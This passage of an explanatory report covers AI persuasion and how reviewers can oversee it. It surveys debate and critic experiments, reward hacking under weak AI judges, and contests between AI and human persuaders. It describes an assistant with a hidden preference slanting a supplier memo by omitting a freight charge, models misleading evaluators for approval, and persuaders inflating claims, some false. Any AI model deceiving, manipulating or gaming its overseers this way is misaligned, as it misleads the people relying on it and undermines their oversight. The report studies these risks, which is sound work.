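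Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation, by Akbulut and colleagues, also suggest that influence depends on the subject. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* reports that the model was most effective on financial decisions and least effective on health. Among other behaviours, the researchers measured whether participants invested in a fictional fund, which none of them could have had an opinion about beforehand. That would help to explain the result, but the researchers suggested another reason, which was that safety restrictions seemed to make the model's answers about health more cautious and repetitive.

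We therefore can't assume that the 1-point covert effect, measured in an experiment on economic policy, holds for purchasing, hiring or investment decisions. It could be larger there, because people have weaker opinions to defend, or smaller, because they have money at stake and files to check.

### A reviewer is paid to read

Most of the protections that the sceptics describe are missing when a manager reviews a memo recommending a supplier. She asked for the memo, so it has her attention. She cannot set it aside and forget about it, because someone has to choose a supplier. Reach hardly matters either, since a fraudster who wants one contract approved may need to persuade only one person.

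Tappin's essay partly answers this by arguing that a chatbot's effect depends on what it replaces, and that the alternatives are often flawed too. Political ads, for example, are full of spin and cherry-picking. In the supplier case, a purchasing officer with a friend at Alder might also have left out the freight charge. The AI memo would then be manipulative but no worse than the memo it replaced.

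He finds the same difficulty in the EU's AI Act, which prohibits certain manipulative techniques that lead people to a harmful decision they "would not have otherwise taken". As far as he can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines define "otherwise". The manager could otherwise have had no memo, an even-handed memo from the same assistant, or the purchasing officer's memo. The assistant's actual memo might count as causing harm when compared with the first two alternatives, but not with the third.

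This is a good reason not to judge AI against an imaginary honest adviser. But it only helps to decide whether the AI has made things worse. Even if it hasn't, the manager would still approve the wrong supplier. Replacing many human advisers with one assistant could also make the mistakes more alike, because purchasing officers at different companies have different friends to favour, while an assistant with a hidden preference could favour the same supplier everywhere.

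### Small effects over many decisions

*The Paradox of Small Effects* (Cunningham, 2023) considers why studies of media and peer influence usually find small effects. One possibility is that each study tests only a tiny fraction of the millions of influences on a person, which together can have a large effect. Eight weeks with one chatbot on one policy is also a small part of anyone's political experience.

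Small influences add up to a large one only if enough of them push in the same direction. Rival campaigns can partly cancel each other out in an election, but a company that uses one assistant for all its purchases may have nothing to offset its influence. If the assistant shifted 1% of 2,000 purchases a year to the same supplier, that supplier would gain 20 contracts. Each approval might look reasonable, and the company would have trouble noticing the difference in its annual totals.

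The exposure argument is a better answer for elections. A 1-point shift could raise a 49.5% share of the vote to 50.5% and change the winner, but only if every voter used the chatbot and the change in attitude carried over into votes. If 8% of voters used it, the shift would be 0.08 points, or 800 votes in a race with a million voters. If 40% did, it would be 4,000 votes. Either number could decide a very close race, but most races are not that close.

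The risk to a single close decision depends heavily on which of Kalla's two effects is the better guide. Suppose nine board members vote independently, and each is equally likely to choose Alder or Birch. If a memo raises each member's chance of choosing Alder by 1 percentage point, Alder's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52.5%. If the memo raises each member's chance by 21 points, Alder's chance of winning rises to about 91%.

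The persuasion in a slanted memo is hidden, as it was with the covert chatbot, but the memo stays on the subject throughout, like the open conversation.

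## The view that AI help can keep reviewers ahead

The manager in the supplier case gets one memo from one assistant. Some researchers think she would do much better if a second AI system argued for Birch, because bringing up the freight charge would help its case. She would then only need to look at the line it pointed out in Alder's bid, rather than notice the omission herself.

The idea comes from scalable oversight, which is research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In an early study, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who worked on difficult tasks with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. So an assistant that makes mistakes can still be useful, presumably because people catch some of them.

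### Why hiding a flaw may be harder than finding it

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a review method called debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. They assumed that a convincing lie is harder to tell than to refute. A liar has to keep the whole story consistent with the evidence, while an opponent needs to find only one contradiction.

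Debate is a direct answer to the worry that AI persuasion will grow faster than people's resistance to it. The AI that wrote the memo faces another AI, which can improve just as fast. The manager's resistance matters less, because she only has to recognise a good objection. The prospect of an opponent may also discourage slanted memos. An assistant rewarded in training for winning approval gains from leaving out the freight charge only when nobody is likely to mention it.

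### How a debate works

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. Their procedure had five steps:

1. The researchers picked a question about a story and two possible answers, the right one and a tempting wrong one.
2. They assigned one answer to each of two AI debaters. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not.
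3. Both debaters wrote an opening argument of up to 150 words at the same time. A program compared their quotations with the story and marked each one as verified or unverified.
4. In two more rounds, each debater read the other's previous argument and replied to it.
5. The judge read the whole exchange, chose an answer and gave a level of confidence.

The researchers compared debate with one-sided advice, called "consultancy". In consultancy, a single AI argued for an assigned answer in up to 300 words per round, while the judge, or another AI standing in for the judge, asked it questions. The researchers assigned it the wrong answer half the time, and the judge could not tell when.

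One-sided advice, which is right half the time, resembles what the manager has now, but an ordinary assistant is probably right more often. One-sided advice is therefore a weak baseline to compare debate against, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues concede in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024).

### Experiments with human judges

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the question and the two answers got 60% right. One-sided advice raised this to 78%, and debate raised it to 88%. In an earlier study, people who could read the story scored 89% on similarly hard questions, so debate gave judges much of the benefit of reading it. Judges in the debates were also more accurate when they were more confident. When the researchers dropped every debate verdict with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of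 those.

Most of the judges' errors in debates happened because the debater with the right answer had chosen weak quotations. With one-sided advice, most errors happened because judges failed to get a misleading adviser to reveal the key passage. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the same problem in an older experiment, where human advisers caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. The supplier memo misleads in this way, and an opponent helps because it has a reason to quote the missing passage.

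*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on disputed facts instead of fiction. Its 68 participants, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged whether claims about the disease were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o played both the debaters and the lone adviser, and could cite reference sources. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 sessions of one-sided advice. Most of debate's advantage came from people with mainstream views. Among the sceptics, debate was 4.7 percentage points ahead of one-sided advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

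One-sided advice made only a small difference on average, but it often misled judges when the adviser was wrong. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, they ended with the right answer in only 49% of sessions.

The most recent trial used much stronger debaters but got weaker results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged one case. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while one-sided advice left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

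That 16-point rise probably overstates the effect of debate. The researchers had recruited about half of the judges for their mistaken beliefs, and the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. Judges who became confused and guessed would also have moved up toward 50%. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, the final 9-point gap between debate and one-sided advice could be due to chance.

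| Experiment | What judges could check | Right answers without help | After one-sided advice | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations that a program had compared with the story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Arguments that cited reference sources | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Little beyond the arguments and their own knowledge | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

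Judges did best where they had verified evidence, even though the debaters in that experiment were the oldest and least capable of the three. The experiments also differed in subjects and participants, so the table can't show that the evidence caused the better result. But Khan and colleagues think their result depends on verified evidence. Without verified quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to check.

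### When reading the file is better

Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study tested more kinds of task, with AI models in place of human judges. In three of its nine sets of questions, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, and most judges did better with a debate than with the question alone. But judges who read the article did best. On the mathematics, logic and general-knowledge questions, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, judges did little or no better with a debate than when they answered directly.

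The manager should therefore read both bids, rather than judge a debate about them, if she has access to them and an afternoon to spare. Debate becomes more useful when the bids are too long or too technical for her to read.

An opponent can also lead reviewers to reject sound advice. In another part of the study, the AI chose which answer to defend, as a real assistant would. Without an opponent, judges tended to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. With one, they caught many more of the wrong answers (a higher hit rate) but also rejected more of the right ones (a higher false-alarm rate). On the questions with a hidden article, the AI chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate overall without an opponent. A company whose assistant is usually right could therefore lose more by rejecting good recommendations than it gains by avoiding bad ones, unless the bad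 ones are much more expensive.

### A single critique

A critic that is free to agree might partly avoid that drawback. The critic is a second AI that looks for problems in a piece of work, and no debate has to follow.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained AI critics to find mistakes in AI-written code. When the mistakes were naturally occurring, evaluators preferred the AI critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that earlier raters had called "flawless". They sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with a critic did this less often than the critic alone and caught about as many real bugs. Code suits this method well because a reviewer can often run it to see whether an alleged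 bug is real.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps an AI judge. One AI solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. In three of the five combinations of models they tried, the critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts compared with one-sided advice. Judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often. In the other two combinations, the critic made no difference.

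Where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two combinations without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critique to read, instead summarising the critic's objection as testimony. A busy manager might likewise open fewer files when she has a memo and a critique than when she has the memo alone. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable to the first critique, which makes the method simpler to try.

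### Training with an opponent

Wen and colleagues' models, trained to win their evaluators' approval, learned to mislead them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. The judge had no access to the correct answers.

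Without a critic, the model became better at getting the judge to accept its solutions, while its accuracy peaked and then fell. When the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model reached 74.7% accuracy, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but it also kept accuracy near the peak. That stability matters more in practice, because a developer without the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

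The method worked only because the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think a critic trained this way will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. A company that installs a critic therefore adds a second AI that could become manipulative.

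### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

Debate depends on the honest side being able to point to the mistake in the other side's argument. In 2020 Barnes described "obfuscated arguments", in which the honest side cannot do this. Her example was testing whether a number is prime.

Suppose a debater claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, and divides the claim into a thousand smaller ones, each stating that the number has no factor in a certain range. Exactly one is false. The opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong, because quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. But finding the false claim would take far too long, and the debater may not know which one it is either. A judge who checked 50 of the claims at random would have a 5% chance of hitting the false one. A mistake in a ten-year forecast of shipping costs could be hard to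 find for the same reason, among hundreds of assumptions that each look reasonable.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a different role for the opponent. One debater, the prover, still divides the argument into steps. The opponent, called the estimator, gives the probability that each step is true and does not have to identify the false one. In the example, the estimator could give each of the thousand claims a 99.9% chance of being true. That implies about one claim is false, which is enough to invalidate an argument that needs all thousand to be true. To show that the estimates are wrong, the prover would have to tell the false claim from the true ones, which it cannot do either.

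The proposal is mathematical and assumes idealised debaters, so it doesn't show whether a human judge could follow such an exchange. The experiments with human judges don't help much because their debates were short. Khan and colleagues' debaters wrote at most 450 words each, and Carro and colleagues' wrote about 300, which left little room to hide a mistake.

### Judges who follow style

Judges may also favour the side that sounds better. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used short detective stories in which one AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. They kept the story the same but rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, by making them longer, adding jargon, using logical fallacies or relying on information from the start of the debate. Each of 369 participants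 read one debate and named the culprit.

The rewriting moved verdicts toward the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). An even split among judges would become about 59% for that side, whether or not it was right. After giving their verdicts, only 30% of judges could identify which side had used the manipulative style. They were less likely than the others to have chosen that side (48% against 63%), but some may have named it because they had already rejected it.

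The 8.6 points may not be typical, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models, which selects for manipulation that works. They also did not test one-sided advice, so the experiment shows that style still matters in a debate, but not whether having an opponent makes it matter more or less. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. With only four stories and a fixed speaking order in each, that difference could be because two of the stories were easier.

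Reviewers might do better if they were told to focus on physical evidence. Participants whose explanations concentrated on it were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But people who reason well may be drawn to physical evidence, so telling everyone to look at it might not help as much as that gap suggests. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a procedure that accepts an AI's claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often a false claim gets through. Eloquence would then matter very little, but someone has to design checks that fit the claim.

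### Models with the same blind spots

An opponent can only point out problems it notices. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that if capable models tend to make the same mistakes, using one to check another gives less protection than it seems to.

In all three experiments in the table above, the two debaters were copies of one model. Suppose both copies overlook the appendix that lists Alder's freight rates. The one arguing for Birch would attack Alder's delivery record and never mention freight, and the manager might trust the memo more because it had survived a debate. Assigning opposite sides gives some protection, since the debater for Birch has to search for anything that favours Birch, but it can't supply a fact that neither copy can find or understand.

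The obvious response is to use different models. Carro and colleagues found some evidence that this helps, although they varied the judges rather than the debaters. They set up panels of seven AI judges who discussed a debate before giving their final answers. When the panel mixed several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. When all seven judges were copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be due to chance. The mixed panels also gave each judge a different personality and background, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference. Models from different companies may still share blind spots if they were trained on much of the same text.

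### Questions of emphasis and value

Every task in the experiments described so far had one right answer, but the choice between Alder and Birch may not have one. A company can reasonably pay more for reliable delivery, and two honest managers with the same files might choose differently. Two honest editors might also disagree about which facts belong at the top of an article.

Debate can still help with part of the problem. The claim that Alder bills freight separately can be checked, even if the claim that Alder is the better choice cannot. If an opponent brings up the omitted fact, that fixes the memo's main defect, and the manager can then decide how much the fact matters without needing a verdict on who won the debate.

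But the two sides of a debate may not argue equally well. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) studied debates on questions without a correct answer. The researchers asked models which position they preferred to defend, and found that the models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. If the company's assistant has a hidden preference for Alder, a copy of it assigned to argue for Birch might make a weaker case, and the manager would wrongly conclude that Alder had won a fair contest. A debate can also give a false impression of balance, because both sides get equal space even when one has almost nothing to say.

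### Does persuasive skill favour the honest side?

Debate will keep reviewers ahead only if greater persuasive skill helps the side arguing for the truth more than the side arguing against it. If it helped the dishonest side more, each new generation of models would make the judge's verdicts less accurate.

Khan and colleagues tested this by making debaters more persuasive without telling them which answers were right. In one method, a model wrote up to sixteen versions of an argument and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. As the debaters improved, the judge became more accurate, because the side with the right answer gained more. But when the judge heard from a single adviser with no opponent, more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate. The questions were about a story that both debaters could quote, so these results may not hold for other kinds of questions.

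Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study confirmed only part of this. Every debater they tested was more persuasive when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. But with more skilled debaters, this advantage grew only slightly on tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, and it showed no clear trend on the other text tasks. Both studies used AI judges to measure the effect of debaters' skill. The experiments with human judges each used debaters of a single skill level, so they can't show whether people judge better or worse as debaters improve.

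The honest side may also have had an advantage that won't last, because developers had trained all these models to be honest, which probably made them worse at defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

In the supplier case, more skill helps the debater for Birch find and explain the freight charge, but the debater for Alder cannot remove it from the bid. If they are arguing about which company will be the better partner in ten years, neither has a line like that to quote, and a more skilful debater for Alder might win more often.

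## How persuasive AI systems are and where their advantage comes from

In the largest contest between AI and expert human persuaders so far, AI was more persuasive than every group of humans it faced. Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The source of AI's advantage matters more to reviewers than its size, because the source suggests what they should look for in a text and whether they could notice it.

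### Contests with human persuaders

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a 0–100 scale. A program then matched them at random with an AI system or a human persuader, without telling them which. Participants typically exchanged messages with the persuader for about 14 minutes and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic instead. People's answers can drift when they are asked the same question twice, and researchers use the control group to measure this drift. If two groups started at the same average, and the control group finished at 50 and the AI group at 63, the AI's effect would be 13 percentage points.

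The researchers tried to give the humans a good chance. They ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 ordinary people and invited the best 87. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The third expert group was 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in each expert group won prizes of up to £1,000.

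| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The lead in the last row uses only AI conversations from the coaching experiment, so it isn't exactly comparable with the rows above. In that experiment, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

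No individual human did better than the AI average. In the first two experiments, the best human had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. AI's lead was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points instead of 7.0).

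Chen and colleagues found a comparable gap between AI and campaign ads. They asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. A video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and a conversation with an AI raised it by 20.3. But a conversation holds people's attention for longer than a short video, so skill alone doesn't explain the difference.

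### From opinions to actions

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more. However, the sums were tiny, and people are probably more willing to give away a bonus they have just received than a company's budget.

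*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* used real petitions, which participants signed with their names and email addresses. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Across versions of the AI, the effect on opinions was not clearly correlated with the effect on signatures. Of eight strategies, telling the AI to argue with facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised the share who signed by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points.

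Approving a supplier is an action, so these results matter for the manager in the supplier case. An assistant might get her signature by asking her to agree to a series of small steps, or by helping her plan the handover to Alder before she has finished comparing the bids. A reviewer who checked only the memo's factual claims would miss that kind of influence.

### Many claims, delivered quickly

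AI's lead in changing opinions seems to come from how much information it can fit into a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by removing the AI's advantage in speed and length. They delayed each reply by about 92 seconds and adjusted the AI's instructions daily until its messages were, on average, about as long as a debater's.

Under these limits, the AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters fell to zero (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The changes in participants' ratings of their partner fit this explanation. Their scores for argument strength and for how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their scores for feeling understood and for enjoying the conversation fell by about half as much.

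The researchers then compared 13 groups of conversations, such as those with elite debaters or with a particular AI model. The number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between the groups. The number of *accurate* claims explained only 75%.

The number of accurate claims predicts persuasion less well than the total number of claims because it leaves out false claims, which also persuade. Suppose two persuaders each make 20 accurate claims and one adds 10 false ones. If people find the false claims just as convincing, the persuader who adds them will change people's views more, even though both made the same number of accurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

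It is less certain that the number of claims causes the persuasion. Slowing the AI down changed its speed, message length and number of claims all at once, and there were only 13 groups. Coaching also added about 1.6 claims to each of the debaters' conversations, an increase of 54%, which implies that they went from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 claims but was no more persuasive than they were. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or something besides the number of claims also matters.

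Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They tested models with a plain instruction to persuade and with an instruction to rely on information. In their first experiment, three of the four models were slightly more persuasive when told to rely on information, but the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 17.1 points to 12.7.

If the number of claims does cause persuasion, there are several possible reasons. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing what is on it. That last possibility should worry reviewers most, because a busy reviewer is especially likely to judge a report by how thorough it looks. (It also suggests limiting the length of AI messages, a safeguard that does not require anyone to spot manipulation.)

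### The cost in accuracy

Pushing a model to be more persuasive tends to make it less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. An AI fact-checker rated 466,769 of the models' claims and judged 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

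Telling the models to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o received that instruction, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, which is between six and seven false claims. The averages across all combinations were 5.6 claims and 16%, or about one false claim per conversation.

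The false claims seem to be a by-product of this approach, not the reason it works. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many facts may run out of accurate ones.

When someone pushes an AI hard to be persuasive, its text will probably contain more errors, which gives fact-checkers something to find. Removing the errors is worthwhile, but the accurate claims would still persuade readers and could still be a slanted selection, as in the supplier memo, which contained no errors.

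The loss of accuracy is not inevitable either. In the 2026 contests, some models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

### The feeling of being lied to

As mentioned earlier, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense of being lied to. This is the most important result for a reviewer who hopes to sense that a text is unreliable without checking it.

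With a correlation that low, suspicion was almost the same whether the persuader had been careful or careless with the facts. Just 0.25% of the variation in suspicion (the correlation squared) is associated with variation in accuracy.

The figure implies that if two conversations were picked at random, the one that felt more dishonest would contain the larger share of false claims about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This assumes that both perceived dishonesty and the share of false claims follow bell curves.

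The true correlation may be somewhat stronger, because an automated fact-checker makes mistakes, and random mistakes pull a correlation toward zero. It would also have been low if few participants suspected their partner at all. But it would have to be several times larger before suspicion became a useful guide to what to check. A company that tells its managers to look into anything that "seems off" is relying on a signal that barely worked in these conversations.

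### When people already know the answer

People can do better if they have some independent knowledge. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues gave participants a ten-question quiz and paid them for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. They paid the human persuaders for success and told the quiz takers that their partner's input might not be helpful.

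People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 78% when a human argued for the right answer and to 82% when Claude did. It fell to 62% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55% when Claude did.

Claude's lead over human persuaders was larger when it argued for wrong answers. Participants followed Claude to the wrong answer 46% of the time and humans 35% of the time. For right answers, the figures were 89% and 85%. Some of the difference between the two leads must be because there was little room to improve on 85%. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 was clearly more persuasive than humans only when it argued for wrong answers, although the human results came from the first experiment.

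Participants also became warier as the quiz went on. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point with each question. The decline was clear only on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Some participants stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, and they then followed 60.5% of its suggestions, down from 72.6%. Human persuaders lost no influence in the same situation.

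People can learn to distrust an AI that misleads them, but only if they catch it doing so. The manager would read the next memo more carefully if she knew about Alder's freight charges. If the memo leaves out something she has never heard of, she learns nothing from the experience, and she may even trust the assistant more because the contract went through smoothly.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's lead came partly from sounding certain, since it used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often than humans did. The 2026 contests don't support this as a general explanation, because the AI systems in them used fewer such words than the human persuaders and still won.

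### Fading effects and unusual conditions

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the first three experiments. Among the 2,782 who rated the proposals again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Participants from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

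Persuasion that fades is less of a worry for an election several months away than for a decision someone makes straight after reading. If the manager signs a five-year contract that afternoon, Alder keeps the contract even if she has forgotten the memo by spring. She may also read a new memo every week, and the researchers don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

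The conditions of these experiments were also unlike those of most workplaces. The people being persuaded were paid volunteers, and nothing important depended on their answers. Every conversation was in text, so the human persuaders couldn't use their voice or presence. The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages, so the debaters had to type out even the arguments they had prepared.

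The persuaders and participants were also strangers. A doctor writing to her own patient, or a salesperson writing to an old client, might do much better than the canvassers did. But a manager who has used her company's AI assistant every day for a year knows it well too. She might trust it more as a result, or she might have learned where it tends to go wrong.

### Emails, articles and other single messages

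Most emails and articles are single messages rather than conversations, and AI has shown little or no lead over human writers in that format. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 25,982 US adults in the spring of 2024. Each participant read one message of 150 to 250 words, except those in the control group, who read none. The researchers chose this format because it resembles an email, a social media post or a short opinion article.

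A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 points, but no model was significantly more persuasive than the messages human researchers wrote. Persuasiveness increased less and less as models got larger. The researchers projected that a model about a hundred times larger than their estimate for the leading models would be only about 1.25 points more persuasive.

Other comparisons also found AI about as persuasive as human writers, or slightly more so. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* found that AI messages worked about as well as those by laypeople, but it did not test professional campaigners. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) asked GPT-4.5 and human writers for charity appeals of up to 280 characters. In two experiments with about 650 people each, readers donated slightly more of a 10-cent bonus after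 reading the AI's appeals. The human writers were students trained in behavioural science in one experiment and paid laypeople in the other.

The meta-analysis that Tadepalli cites fits this pattern. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found practically no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans across 17,422 participants. AI was ahead by only 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.09 according to the preprint.

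The meta-analysis is compatible with the large AI lead in the 2026 contests. Seven of its twelve comparisons used single messages, and none of the models was newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. It also included too few studies to show whether the age of the model or the format made the difference.

A single message can still be persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more. The short message therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

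If AI's lead comes from producing information quickly, that would explain why the lead shrinks in single messages, since someone with a day to write 200 words can fit in as many facts as an AI can. But the lead could return when an email's recipient replies and the AI answers within a second, or when a report has no length limit. A twenty-page recommendation has room for far more than 37 claims, and these experiments did not test anything that long. They also did not compare single messages from the strongest 2026 models with those of professional writers.

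## Whether readers can recognise AI influence in emails and articles

Most studies of what readers notice ask them to guess whether a person or an AI wrote a text. These guesses are easy to score because the researchers know the answer, but knowing who wrote a text doesn't show whether it is slanted, as the supplier memo illustrated. Authorship is still useful to know for an email from a stranger or an article under a human byline, because a reader who suspects an AI wrote it might check the contents more carefully.

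### Guesses by ordinary readers

Ordinary readers do little better than chance at telling AI writing from human writing. In six experiments published in 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 4,600 people to judge whether a person or an AI had written short self-descriptions. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) gives their accuracy as 50–52% and cites other research in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Participants in the 2023 experiments tended to associate human writing with first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family, all of which an AI system can easily produce.

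In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested AI text written to imitate human habits. They studied 1,000 real Amazon reviews and told OpenAI's o1 model to copy their slang, uneven lengths and spelling mistakes. Then 288 UK adults each judged 25 real reviews and 25 AI-written ones, and got 50.8% right. They flagged 35.8% of the AI-written reviews as AI, and 34.2% of the real ones.

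Flags like these are about as accurate as picking reviews at random. If 10 reviews in 100 came from an AI, these readers would flag about 4 of them, along with 31 of the 90 human ones, so only about one flag in ten would be correct. Their average confidence was still about 67 out of 100, and more confident people were no more accurate. Participants also tended to distrust glowing reviews, which made AI-written complaints harder for them to catch.

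Professional experience doesn't reliably help readers recognise AI writing. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study in which university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones. It also describes spine surgeons who could not identify AI-written application statements and running coaches who often could not identify AI-written training plans, but those two studies had only eight and six evaluators.

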